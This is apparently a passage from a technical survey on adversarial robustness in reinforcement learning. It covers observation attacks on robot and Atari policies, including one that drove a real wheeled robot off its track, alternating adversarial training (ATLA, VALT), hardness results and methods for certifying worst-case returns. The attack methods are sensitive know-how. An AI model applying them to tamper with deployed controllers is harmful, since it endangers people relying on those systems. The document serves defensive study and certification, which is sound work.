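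Fan and colleagues did not test an attacker trained against the policy, so their study cannot show how much training would have added. It does show how useful the policy's gradients are to an attacker, including in tests on a real wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. Their attack made the robot leave the track in all 5 runs with the real policy's gradients and in 17 of 19 runs with the surrogate's. Random noise never did so in 5 runs. MAD depended more on the real policy, making the robot leave the track in all 5 runs with the real gradients but in only 4 of 10 with the surrogate's. In all these runs, the attacker altered the robot's speed and turning rate readings and the numbers its software had extracted from the camera image, so the results do not show that tampering with the camera's view could have the same effect.

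An analyst can also use the true environment to choose between attacks without training an attacker. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) runs candidate attacks against the policy, measures the damage and uses the results to choose the next candidates. On 26 Atari games with DreamerV3, this search lowered rewards more than twice as much as random search with the same number of trials. Part of that gain may come from larger perturbations, because the search also chooses the budget. To bound the worst case for a particular budget, the analyst would have to fix ε before searching.

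## The two-sided game, in which the policy is trained against its attacker

In every case so far, the policy had finished training before the attacker arrived. A designer who expects attacks can instead choose the policy with the attacker in mind. The best the designer can achieve is

max over π of min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

which is the highest worst-case return of any policy. The inner minimum is the attacker's MDP again. The outer maximum is harder to find, because the policy has to act on readings that may not reveal which state it is in.

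### A policy facing a known attacker

Suppose first that the attacker follows a fixed rule, showing reading ŝ in true state s with a known probability ν(ŝ|s). Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that the policy then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker receives an observation related to the true state instead of the state itself. By contrast, they note, a fixed adversary that pushes the robot directly is just part of the dynamics, so the policy still faces an ordinary MDP.

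In an MDP, the best policy needs only the present state. In a POMDP, earlier readings and actions also help. For example, an attacker might report position 5 both when a car is at position 4 and when it is at position 6. The reading does not separate the two cases, but a car that was at position 3 and moves one position at a time must now be at 4. In general, the policy can keep a belief b(s), which is a probability for each true state, and update it after taking action a and receiving the next reading ŝ':

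b'(s') ∝ ν(ŝ'|s') Σₛ p(s'|s,a) b(s).

The sum uses the dynamics to predict where the action has taken the agent. The factor ν then gives more weight to states where the attacker was more likely to show this reading. The best response to a known attacker therefore depends on both p and ν.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on the gridworld in which the strongest attack kept leading the best memoryless policy into a trap. They gave the full model of the map and that attacker to SARSOP, a program that solves POMDPs. It produced a controller with eight internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the next reading determines which state follows. With this small memory, the agent earned close to the perfect reward despite the attack.

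That result covers only the attacker that was strongest against the original policy, so it is an upper bound on the controller's worst-case return. Finding the exact value would require solving a new MDP for the attacker.

### Attacking a policy with memory

The new attacker's MDP has to include the controller's memory. If the policy has memory m, its action comes from π(a|m,ŝ), and its memory then changes to some m' that depends on the reading and perhaps the action. The Bellman equation becomes:

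V(s,m) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|m,ŝ) Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s',m')].

A false reading affects both the policy's present action and what it will remember later. Suppose a car ignores any position reading that has jumped more than a metre beyond what its speed explains, and the attacker may shift readings by up to three metres. The car ignores a sudden shift of three metres but accepts shifts of one, two and then three metres over three steps. To plan these shifts, the attacker must know which reading the car last accepted. The best false reading can therefore differ between two visits to the same true state.

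An eight-state controller on a map with 100 cells gives the attacker's MDP 800 states. A policy that remembers its last four readings has up to 100 million possible memories, because each reading could be any of the 100 cells. McMahan and colleagues show that the size of the attacker's MDP is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the policy, but the policy's size here means the size of a full table from remembered histories to actions, which grows exponentially with the number of readings remembered.

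Neural networks usually store their memory as continuous numbers, so its possible states can't be listed one by one. When Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained robot policies with memory, they used an LSTM, a standard network of this type, for both the policy and the attacker.

### Why there may be no best memoryless policy

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that this can fail under observation attacks, using the three-state example in which the attacker can show any state in place of any other. The agent can stay where it is or move from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, or from S3 back to S1. It earns 1 for moving out of S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. (The paper's printed list of transitions contradicts its rewards in S2 and S3, but the returns it reports match these rules.)

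Six of the eight deterministic memoryless policies stay on some readings and move on others, so the attacker can trigger the wrong action in every state. The other two each take the same action on every reading. The table gives worst-case returns with γ = 0.99.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six that respond to readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
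| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 10%, otherwise stay | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

From S1, the policy that picks actions at random with equal probability beats all eight deterministic policies, so none of them matches or beats it from every state. A random policy that moves only 10% of the time has a higher return than the equal-probability policy from all three states.

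Even among random policies, none is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, a policy must stay with certainty whenever it sees S2 or S3, and also whenever it sees S1, because the attacker can show S1 in either state. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from S1, where other policies earn 50 or more, so the designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

If the designer knows that every episode starts in S1, a policy with a very small memory can solve the problem. It moves on its first step and stays on every later one, which earns 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and no attacker can affect it because it ignores its readings. The designer needs the dynamics to find this plan. If the agent started in S3, the same plan would move it to S1 and leave it there, for a return of 0.

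### Which versions of the game are tractable

McMahan and colleagues describe the contest as a single partially observable turn-based stochastic game. They take the four turns of their attacker's MDP and add a fifth, in which the policy chooses its action freely. The attacker sees everything, but the policy sees only the altered observation.

The designer commits to a policy first, and the attacker then chooses the attack that best serves the attacker's own goal. If several attacks serve that goal equally well, the designer assumes the attacker will choose the one that lowers the policy's return most. The best defence, known as a Stackelberg solution, is the policy with the highest return under the attack chosen this way. When the attacker gains exactly what the policy loses, this solution coincides with a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

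How hard the solution is to find depends mostly on whether the attacker can alter observations. The table assumes that the environment is finite, that the policy sees the true state when there is no attack, and that either the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot alter them.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Strongest attack on a fixed policy | Polynomial time |
| Best defence, observation attacks allowed | NP-hard, even approximately and with memoryless policies |
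| Best defence, no observation attacks, attacker only wants to lower the return | Polynomial time |
| Best defence, no observation attacks, attacker has goals of its own, fixed time limit | Polynomial time |

Finding the best defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses POMDPs in which each state produces one fixed observation. If B(s) contains only that observation, the attacker has no choice to make, and the best defence is the solution to the POMDP, which is known to be NP-hard to find. The difficulty comes from the hidden state and would remain even if the attacker were completely predictable.

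McMahan and colleagues solve the tractable game with a time limit by working backwards from the last step. At each state, they find the attacker's best reply to each of the policy's actions, then pick the action that does best after that reply. This method needs a written model of the environment. They also show that a designer can learn the best defence against a purely hostile attacker from a polynomial number of samples, again only if there are no observation attacks.

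NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and some small ones can be solved. Kaplowitz and colleagues, for example, solved a 12-decision stretch of Freeway with both sides adapting. In some environments, the policy can also avoid the attack. In McMahan and colleagues' lava grid, the policy that keeps its full score under attack takes a route the attacker cannot reach. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in fog, and making a network less sensitive to its input does not teach it which bridge to take.

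### Alternating training

For robots, Zhang and colleagues (2021) approximate the game with alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It trains the policy and an SA-RL attacker together:

1. Hold the attacker's network fixed, run the policy on the attacker's false readings for a batch of steps, and update the policy with PPO to raise its return.
2. Hold the policy fixed, run another batch, and update the attacker to lower the return.
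3. Repeat until training ends.

Each side gets one update per round, so neither fully adapts before the other changes. The policy's networks receive only the false readings. Giving them the true state during training led to worse results.

ATLA needs only sampled episodes, but the attacker must receive the true state at every step. A simulator can provide that state, but a real robot may have no sensor that measures it.

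Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies with each method, ranked them by their returns under the older attacks, and reported the median policy. The table gives that policy's clean return, then its return under the strongest of the attacks they tried, which included SA-RL. "Penalty" means the SA-PPO penalty on actions that change under small perturbations.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
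|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Penalty only (SA-PPO) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
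| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

The full combination did best under attack on all four robots. On Ant, its return was 3,765 under attack and 5,359 without an attack. Memory improved the attacked return on every robot when training included an attacker. It had little effect otherwise, as expected, because ordinary training doesn't expose the policy to false readings.

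On Ant, most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty. ATLA with memory reached only 716, compared with 2,511 for the penalty alone. SA-RL attackers perform poorly with observations as large as Ant's, so the attacker used in training may have been too weak to improve the policy much.

### The cost of practising against an attacker

Alternating training uses many episodes because it trains the attacker as well as the policy. Nakanishi and colleagues report 10 million steps for ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as for ordinary PPO in their tests.

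VALT (virtual alternative training) avoids the attacker's share. For a fixed policy, the attacker's expected reward is the policy's expected return with the sign reversed, so both can use one critic. The policy's critic learns Q(s,a), the expected return after action a in true state s if the attack continues. The value of showing reading ŝ is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy would take on seeing ŝ. Unlike the one-step critic attacks, this accounts for attacks at later steps.

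In one version, VALT-SOFT, the attacker shows each permitted reading with probability proportional to exp(−V(s,ŝ)/α), where V(s,ŝ) is that average plus a small bonus for varied actions. A smaller α makes the attacker stronger. If V is 10 for one of two permitted readings and 8 for the other, the attacker shows the more harmful one 88% of the time when α is 1 but 55% when α is 10. In the other version, VALT-EPS, the attacker has a fixed probability of showing the most harmful reading it can find, and otherwise shows a random permitted one.

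VALT trains its policies with SAC, which stores past steps and reuses them, whereas PPO discards each batch after an update. The table compares clean returns with returns under the strongest of eight attacks, averaged over 20 episodes. The step counts in the last column apply to all three SAC methods.

| Robot | ATLA | ATLA steps | SAC with penalty only | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | SAC steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
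| Hopper | 3,484 / 1,806 | 10M | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 0.5M |
| Walker2d | 3,948 / 2,359 | 10M | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 1.5M |
| HalfCheetah | 5,082 / 3,504 | 10M | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 1M |
| Ant | 5,433 / 2,408 | 20M | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 | 3M |

Part of the saving comes from SAC itself. Another method in the same paper, which trains a SAC policy against an attacker trained with PPO, helps separate the two effects. It needed 5 million more steps than VALT on three of the robots and 10 million more on Ant. Its return under the strongest attack was also lower than that of VALT-EPS on every robot, though only by 14 points on Hopper.

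Training with an attacker helps less consistently. On Hopper, ordinary SAC with no protection already kept a return of 2,979 under attack. On Walker2d, the penalty alone did better than either version of VALT. On Ant, the highest attacked return in the comparison, 3,196, came from a PPO policy trained with the penalty and no attacker. VALT clearly helped on HalfCheetah, but its clean return was about 45% below ordinary SAC's 10,985.

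### Attack strength and the loss of clean return

Li and colleagues (2025) found that training a policy against the strongest attacker at every stage reduced its clean return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. It raised the return under the strongest attack from 79 to 1,001 on Hopper, from 336 to 1,270 on Walker2d, from −213 to 1,079 on HalfCheetah and from −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant. The Ant policy trained this way lost almost nothing under attack, but its clean return was only 1,709.

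Li and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable in principle. They consider attackers that can show the policy only readings with the same best action as the true state. A policy that takes the best action for every reading still takes the best action under attack, so it is the best policy with or without an attacker. This is the unchanged-action argument applied to the best policy.

The condition fails in the three-state example and in the gridworld, where the best move often differs between neighbouring cells. Li and colleagues believe it holds in most practical tasks. But a robot's best torque usually changes at least slightly with its readings, so the condition can hold only approximately. Checking it also requires knowing the best action in each state, which depends on the dynamics.

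Even when one policy is best in both senses, training may not find it. Gradient methods change a network a little at a time and stop when no small change helps. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, training against the strongest attacker approaches such a stopping point, but that point may not be the best policy. If the attacker in training is only approximately the strongest, their bound also includes an error that more training does not remove.

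They say the return is lost because the strong attacker creates many extra stopping points where the policy is hard to attack but earns little, and training gets stuck at one of them. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training. They report that it gives better clean and attacked returns than always using the strongest attacker.

Nakanishi and colleagues ran into a similar problem on Ant. Training VALT-SOFT entirely on attacked readings made the policy too pessimistic and ruined it. Collecting about half of the experience without an attack generally worked well.

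The loss in clean return also varies widely between methods. In the 2021 tests, ATLA without memory or the penalty lowered the clean return by 14% to 30% compared with ordinary PPO. ATLA with both lowered it by 6% on Ant and 14% on Walker2d, and raised it slightly on Hopper.

### Why the next attacker may still succeed

A policy can do perfectly against the attacker it trained with and fail completely against another. Suppose an agent is placed on the left or the right at random at each step, regardless of its actions, and earns 1 for naming the correct side. With γ = 0.9, a policy that names the side in its reading has a clean return of 10. An attacker who always swaps left and right reduces this to 0. The best response is to name the side opposite the reading, which restores the return to 10. But this new policy earns 0 against an attacker who leaves the readings unchanged.

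If each side fully adapts to the other in turn, training repeats this cycle forever. Every policy in the cycle earns 10 against the attacker it trained with and 0 against the next one. The best worst-case return is 5, which the agent can get by ignoring its readings. Even a policy with memory can't guarantee more, because the attacker can always report "left", which gives the agent no information.

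Zhang and colleagues (2021) say that ATLA reliably converges on their robots, but its progress against a given attack is uneven. They tested the version with memory and the penalty at five points during training, using the Robust Sarsa attack each time. On Ant, the return under attack rose from 216 to 4,136 without falling. On Walker2d, it dropped from 1,744 to 739 between 40% and 60% of training, then recovered to 3,239. On Hopper, it fell from 3,181 to 2,244 over the last fifth of training.

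The 3,765 for Ant is also only an upper bound on that policy's worst-case return. The trained attackers in the test used the same learning algorithm as the attacker in training, with similar learning rates. When Nakanishi and colleagues trained an Ant policy of their own with ATLA and the penalty, SA-RL lowered its return to 2,726 and PA-AD to 2,408.

Changing only the attacker's learning algorithm can make a much larger difference. One of their Ant policies trained against a PA-AD attacker that learned with PPO. It kept a return of 4,077 against that kind of attacker, but a PA-AD attacker that learned with SAC lowered its return to −354. Policies that didn't train against an attacker can have the same problem. A Walker2d policy with the penalty had a clean return of 4,323, and no attack that used PPO or a fixed formula brought it below 3,967, but attackers trained with SAC lowered it to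 281.

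## Certifying returns by replaying every possible trajectory in a deterministic game

A lower bound on the worst-case return must hold for every permitted attacker. In a video game with few actions, brute force can sometimes find one. The analyst works out which actions an attacker could cause at each step, runs them all in the simulator, and takes the lowest return. CROP includes a search of this kind, CROP-LoRe, for attackers with a per-step budget.

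### Listing the actions an attacker could cause

The search applies to policies that choose actions using a network's score for each one, as DQN policies do. Wu and colleagues first smooth these scores. At each step, the program makes 10,000 copies of the observation, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages each action's score over the copies. The smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average.

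Averaging limits how quickly the scores can change. Let p be an action's average score, rescaled so that the network's scores run from 0 to 1, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the observation moves by a Euclidean distance δ, then σΦ⁻¹(p) changes by at most δ. A perturbation can lower the usual action's score and raise another's at the same time, so it has to cover only half the gap between them. For action k to overtake the usual action, which has score p₁, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least

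rₖ = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(pₖ)].

With σ = 1 and rescaled scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the two alternative actions have radii of 0.29 and 0.68. At a budget of 0.2, the list of possible actions contains only the usual action. At 0.5 it contains two actions, and at 0.7 it contains all three. A larger σ multiplies the radii but blurs the observation, which tends to bring the scores closer together.

Because the averages come from samples, the program allows for an error of about 1.2% of the score range in each. Any action within twice that margin of the top score goes on the list at every budget, so the certified return can be lower than the clean return even when the budget is zero.

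The sampling error also accumulates over the search. Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error in each state and give the overall confidence as 0.95^N, where N is the number of states the search explores in which the attacker could change the action. That is 60% for 10 such states and 0.6% for 100. They expect N to be small because real attackers can usually disturb only a few steps, but the certificate is supposed to cover an attacker who disturbs every step. Dividing the 5% among the states would fix this. Even with a million states, the margin would widen only from 1.2% to 2.9% of the score range, and the lists would be somewhat longer.

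### A tree worked by hand

The lists come from the policy's network alone. To compute a return from them, the program starts the game and takes one listed action at each state until the episode ends. It then goes back to an earlier state and tries another listed action there. The trajectories form a tree, with the starting state at the root and a complete episode ending at each leaf. The lowest return at any leaf is the certified return.

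Suppose a game lasts three steps and starts in state A. The policy normally takes action a, but the attacker may be able to make it take b instead at the first and third steps. The attacker cannot change the action at the second step with any budget under consideration.

- In A, both actions pay 1. Action a leads to B and b leads to C. The radius of b is 0.1.
- In B, the policy earns 0 and moves to D. In C, it earns 1 and moves to E.
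- In D, action a pays 5 and b pays 0. The radius of b is 0.3.
- In E, action a pays 2 and b pays 1. The radius of b is 0.2.

At a budget of 0.3, the tree has four leaves with returns of 6, 1, 4 and 3, so the certified return is 1. If b gave a reward of 5 in D, the lists would be the same but the certified return would be 3.

Wu and colleagues' program extends a single tree as the budget grows, rather than building a separate tree for each budget. It starts from a budget of zero. At each state it reaches, it runs the actions that the current budget allows and puts the others in a priority queue sorted by radius. When nothing is left to run, it takes the action with the smallest radius from the queue, raises the budget to that radius, and continues the tree from there.

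| Budget | Action taken from the queue | New trajectory | Its return | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A, B, D, always a | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | b in A | A, C, E, then a | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | b in E | A, C, E, then b | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | b in D | A, B, D, then b | 1 | 1 |

The program cannot queue b in E until it has discovered E, which happens at a budget of 0.1. If b in E had a radius of 0.05, the program would run it as soon as it discovered E. The tree does not change between two consecutive radii, so these four rows give the certified return for every budget up to the next radius in the queue.

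If no reward is negative, the program can also skip branches. A search that began at a budget of 0.3 and found the return of 1 first could ignore everything after C, because the policy has already earned 1 by then.

### How fast the tree grows

Each step with two possible actions can double the number of trajectories, so 20 such steps can produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The program also has to compute smoothed scores in every state it visits, which took Wu and colleagues between two and nine seconds per state. At two seconds per state, a search with 20 two-action steps in a row would take about 24 days. If those steps came at every tenth step of a 200-step episode, the search would take about eight months, because the program would also have to compute scores at the nine certified steps between them on each branch. The searches Wu and colleagues ran took between a few hours and five days.

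The program can avoid most of this work when many trajectories reach the same state at the same step. If each of the 20 actions moves the agent one place left or right along a line, the million trajectories pass through only 231 combinations of step and position. The program can store the lowest return obtainable from each combination and reuse it, which amounts to solving the Bellman equation over the states that an attack can reach. CROP-LoRe stores results in this way, but its worst-case running time is still exponential.

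In Pong, the tree tends to branch where the choice of action matters least. Wu and colleagues found that the radii are small while the ball flies towards the opponent and grow quickly as the ball approaches the policy's paddle. They suggest using the ball's known speed to compress the steps in which it travels between the paddles. This would make the tree smaller, but it requires knowledge specific to the game.

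### Certified returns in four games

Wu and colleagues ran the search for 200 steps in Pong and Freeway and for 10 steps in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Highway (a driving simulator). Their results website gives 30 steps for Highway. The shorter episodes make CartPole and Highway much easier to search. CartPole has two actions, so ten steps allow at most 1,024 trajectories. Highway has five, which allow up to 9.8 million trajectories in ten steps and about 10²¹ in 30.

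The paper presents most of its results only as graphs, but it gives some certified returns for Freeway as numbers. RADIAL is a training method that penalises a network when the possible scores of a good and a bad action overlap.

| Training | Budget | Certified return | With more smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN with convex relaxation | 0.001 | 3 (σ = 0.005) | 1 (large σ) |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 2 (σ = 0.75) | 1 (σ = 1.0) |
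| RADIAL | 1.5 | 1 (σ = 1.5) | 0 (σ = 4.0) |

These returns are small because they cover only 200 steps of a game in which good policies score over 30. A budget of 0.001 allows a change of about a quarter of a brightness level in one pixel, while 1.2 allows 3.6 levels in every pixel of an 84 by 84 grey image. The RADIAL certificate of 2 is the more impressive result because it also covers the attackers from earlier sections who could change every pixel by one level. Each value of σ defines a different policy, so an analyst cannot combine the best rows into one guarantee.

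In Freeway, RADIAL had the highest certified returns overall, followed by the two versions of SA-DQN, then training on attacked images and training on noisy ones. In Pong, SA-DQN with convex relaxation did best, but the search certified returns above zero only for small values of σ and small budgets. Wu and colleagues had changed the scoring so that losing a ball carries no penalty, which lets the search skip branches. (The paper says they did this for Freeway, but of the two games only Pong has a ball.) Every policy scores at least zero under this scoring, so a certified return of zero adds no information.

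Three other methods were tested only in CartPole and Highway. One of them, CARRL, picks the action with the highest worst-case score over the permitted readings. It had the best certified returns in Highway with little smoothing, while RADIAL did better with more smoothing.

Wu and colleagues compared the certificates with the returns under attack by running a 10-step gradient attack once per setting, from the same starting state as the search. The exact matches mentioned earlier occurred in Pong, Freeway and CartPole, and they give the worst case only for that smoothed policy, starting state and number of steps. Agreement is easy to achieve in CartPole because the policy earns one point per step and the pole starts so nearly upright that it stays up for about eight steps even if the cart always pushes the same way, so the worst case cannot be far below 10. In Highway, there was a clear gap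 between the certificates and the returns under attack for RADIAL and CARRL with heavy smoothing.

### Exhaustive and greedy searches in RADIAL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL and two ways of estimating the worst-case return. Both methods find the possible actions without adding noise, so their results apply to the original policy. They pass the range of permitted pixel values through the network layer by layer to get lower and upper limits on each action's score. An action counts as possible if its upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit.

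Like CROP-LoRe, their Absolute Worst-Case Reward runs every sequence of listed actions and keeps the lowest return. This is a proven lower bound on the worst-case return if both the policy and the environment are deterministic. The Greedy Worst-Case Reward runs a single trajectory, always taking the listed action that the network scores lowest. Its running time is linear in the length of the episode, but the return it finds is not a guaranteed lower bound.

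The greedy method can miss the worst case, as it does in the three-step game. In A, action a is worth 6 if no attack follows and b is worth 4, so a greedy search with accurate scores takes b. It then takes b again in E and reports a return of 3. The worst-case return is 1, which can be reached only by leaving the first action unchanged.

The greedy result can also be too low, because the list may contain actions that no attacker can cause. Suppose a scores 5 + x and b scores 4.5 + x, where the attacker can choose any x from −1 to 1. The ranges are 4 to 6 and 3.5 to 5.5, so b goes on the list even though a always scores 0.5 higher. CROP's lists can contain such actions too, because its radii compare each alternative only with the usual action. An alternative can go on the list even if another alternative always scores higher.

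If an exhaustive search includes actions that the attacker cannot cause, its certificate is still valid but looser, because extra branches can only lower the minimum. To check a certificate, the analyst can search for permitted images that cause each action on the path to the leaf with the lowest return. If the analyst finds one for every action, the path is a real attack and the certificate is the exact worst case.

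Oikarinen and colleagues compared their two methods on the first 80 steps of Freeway, counting the episodes in which the policy scores a point. The methods gave the same result in every episode at three of the five budgets. At the other two, the greedy method was wrong in 3 of 40 episodes, where it predicted that the policy would score. This is good agreement, but the test has only two outcomes and covers a small part of one game.

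For whole games, they report only the greedy figure. The table compares it with the return under a 10-step gradient attack, for an attacker who can change each pixel by one brightness level. A3C is another standard training algorithm, used here without protection.

| Game | Policy | Return under attack | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237 | 1,197 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL (DQN) | 1,350 | 1,345 |
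| Pong | A3C | 21 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL (DQN) | 44,445 | 45,770 |

For SA-DQN in RoadRunner, a better attack might reduce the return to 0, or the lists might contain many impossible actions. The greedy figure is not enough to tell which. For RADIAL in the same game, the greedy figure is higher than the return under an actual attack, though the difference is within sampling error.

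### Other uses of the search

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) uses a tree search to bound a team's reward. The tree grows faster with more agents. If each of four agents has two possible actions, every step has 16 branches, and five steps produce as many trajectories as 20 steps with one such agent.

Mu and colleagues also point out that testing every agent at every step creates more chances for a false certificate. For the per-step certificates, they use a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false ones. That correction is adequate for counting certified steps, but a return certificate requires every list of actions in the tree to be right, because one missing action could leave out the worst trajectory.

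*COPA* (2022) adapts CROP's tree and queue to an attacker who tampers with the training data instead of the observations. It sorts the queue by the amount of tampering, and its guarantee is deterministic, so no sampling error accumulates.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have larger certified radii. With larger radii, alternative actions join the lists only at higher budgets, so this training could shrink the trees as well as raise the certified return.

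### Why the game must be deterministic

CROP-LoRe needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and in which an action from a given state always has the same result. It does not need written transition probabilities. Wu and colleagues used versions of the Atari games in which a random seed set at the start fixes every chance outcome. Their certificates apply to only one of the game's possible starting states.

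Suppose instead that b in state D pays 0 with probability 70% and 5 with probability 30%. With a budget of 0.3, the lowest expected return an attacker can force is now 1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. A search that runs b once has a 30% chance of getting the reward of 5, in which case it reports a false certified return of 3. A search that includes both outcomes and takes the lowest leaf reports 1, which is a valid bound but assumes b always pays 0. To get 2.5, the program must average over the outcomes of each action before taking the minimum over actions, which requires the outcome probabilities. Chance also enlarges the tree. With two possible actions and two outcomes for each, 20 steps give about 1.1 trillion trajectories.

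An analyst who can set the seed can also repeat the search for many randomly drawn seeds and average the certified returns. Apart from sampling error, the average is a valid lower bound on the worst-case expected return, because each search finds the best attack for its seed and no attacker can do better on that seed. The bound is loose because each attack is chosen to suit random outcomes that an actual attacker couldn't foresee. In the example, the search finds a return of 1 for 70% of seeds and 3 for the rest, which gives an average of 1.6, while the true worst-case expected return is 2.5. The method is also slow, since 50 searches of five days each would take 250 days on one machine.

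## Certifying returns from episodes with added noise

CROP's tree search needs a deterministic game that the analyst can replay from chosen states. Kumar and colleagues certify the expected return without either requirement, using a method called policy smoothing. The policy adds random noise to each observation before acting on it, and the analyst runs many episodes from the start and records the returns. The analyst also doesn't need the environment's transition probabilities or the policy's weights, and the formula for the certificate has no term for the dynamics.

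The added noise sometimes makes the policy take wrong actions, and the recorded returns include the consequences. Certifying a bound on the worst-case return from these episodes is therefore consistent with the idea that such a bound requires the dynamics.

### The guarantee

At each step, the smoothed policy adds to each reading a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then acts on the result. It draws the noise once per step, whereas the policy in CROP's tree search averages its scores over 10,000 noisy copies. The attacker perturbs the observation before the policy adds noise. The attacker knows everything that has happened so far, including earlier noise, but cannot predict the next draw. Its budget B covers the whole episode.

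Suppose that without an attacker, the return reaches some threshold with probability p. Kumar and colleagues prove that under every permitted attack, the return still reaches it with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. If B equals σ, subtracting 1 leaves 1.33, and Φ(1.33) is about 0.91. The table gives the guaranteed probability for other values.

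| Probability without an attacker | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.97% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92% | 67% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 50% | 31% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |

More noise reduces B/σ but usually also reduces p, because the policy's observations are less accurate. For example, a policy might win 99% of episodes with σ = 0.2 and 90% with σ = 0.4. For an attack budget of B = 0.2, the guaranteed win rate is 91% with σ = 0.2 and 78% with σ = 0.4. For B = 0.8, it is 5% with σ = 0.2 and 24% with σ = 0.4.

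### Why the dynamics cancel

The proof compares how likely an episode is with and without an attacker. A full record of the episode lists the states, observations, actions and offsets, where the offset at each step is the noise plus the attacker's perturbation. The probability of this record is a product of two kinds of factors. The first kind is the probability of each new state or action given everything before it, which is determined by the environment and the policy. The second kind is the probability of each offset.

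The attacker affects only the chance of each offset. If a reading is off by 0.3, the policy and the environment respond in the same way whether the noise or the attacker caused the error. Dividing the record's probability with an attacker by its probability without one therefore cancels every factor that involves the dynamics. With xₜ for the offset at step t and Δₜ for the perturbation, what remains is

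exp(Σₜ [2xₜ·Δₜ − |Δₜ|²] / 2σ²).

For a single reading with σ = 1, a perturbation of 1 makes an offset of 2 about 4.5 times as likely and an offset of −1 about a fifth as likely. The attacker can change how often an episode occurs but can't create one that would never occur without the attack.

The rest of the proof finds the most harmful change that a budget of B allows. An episode counts as good if its return reaches the threshold.

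1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, identifies the least favourable case. If good episodes have total probability p without an attacker, an attack reduces that probability most when the good episodes are exactly those with the lowest ratios.
2. An attacker gains nothing by choosing at random. In each situation, at least one of the perturbations it might draw is as harmful as the random mixture.
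3. The attacker may as well use its whole budget. In the least favourable case, enlarging the last perturbation to use up what is left never makes good episodes more likely.
4. Two perturbations can be merged into one. Consider the last two steps at which the attacker acts, with everything before them held fixed. The noise at these steps spreads equally in all directions, and a flat boundary separates the good episodes from the rest. The chance of landing on the good side therefore depends only on the combined length of the two perturbations. If their lengths are 3 and 4, the combined length is 5, and a single perturbation of length 5 at the earlier step has the same effect.
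5. Merging steps in this way from the end of the episode back to the start puts the whole budget on one number in the first observation.

The attack now shifts one normally distributed number by B. An episode is good if this number is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) after the shift.

Real attackers can usually do better than using their whole perturbation budget on the first observation. In Pong, for example, waiting until the ball is near the paddle makes more sense. The proof shows only that no attacker in any environment can do more damage than the first-observation attack does in the least favourable environment. Kumar and colleagues construct such an environment, a one-step game that gives a reward only if the policy's first noisy reading is below a certain value. In this game, the attack reduces the probability of reward to exactly the bound, so nobody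 can improve the bound without assuming something about the environment.

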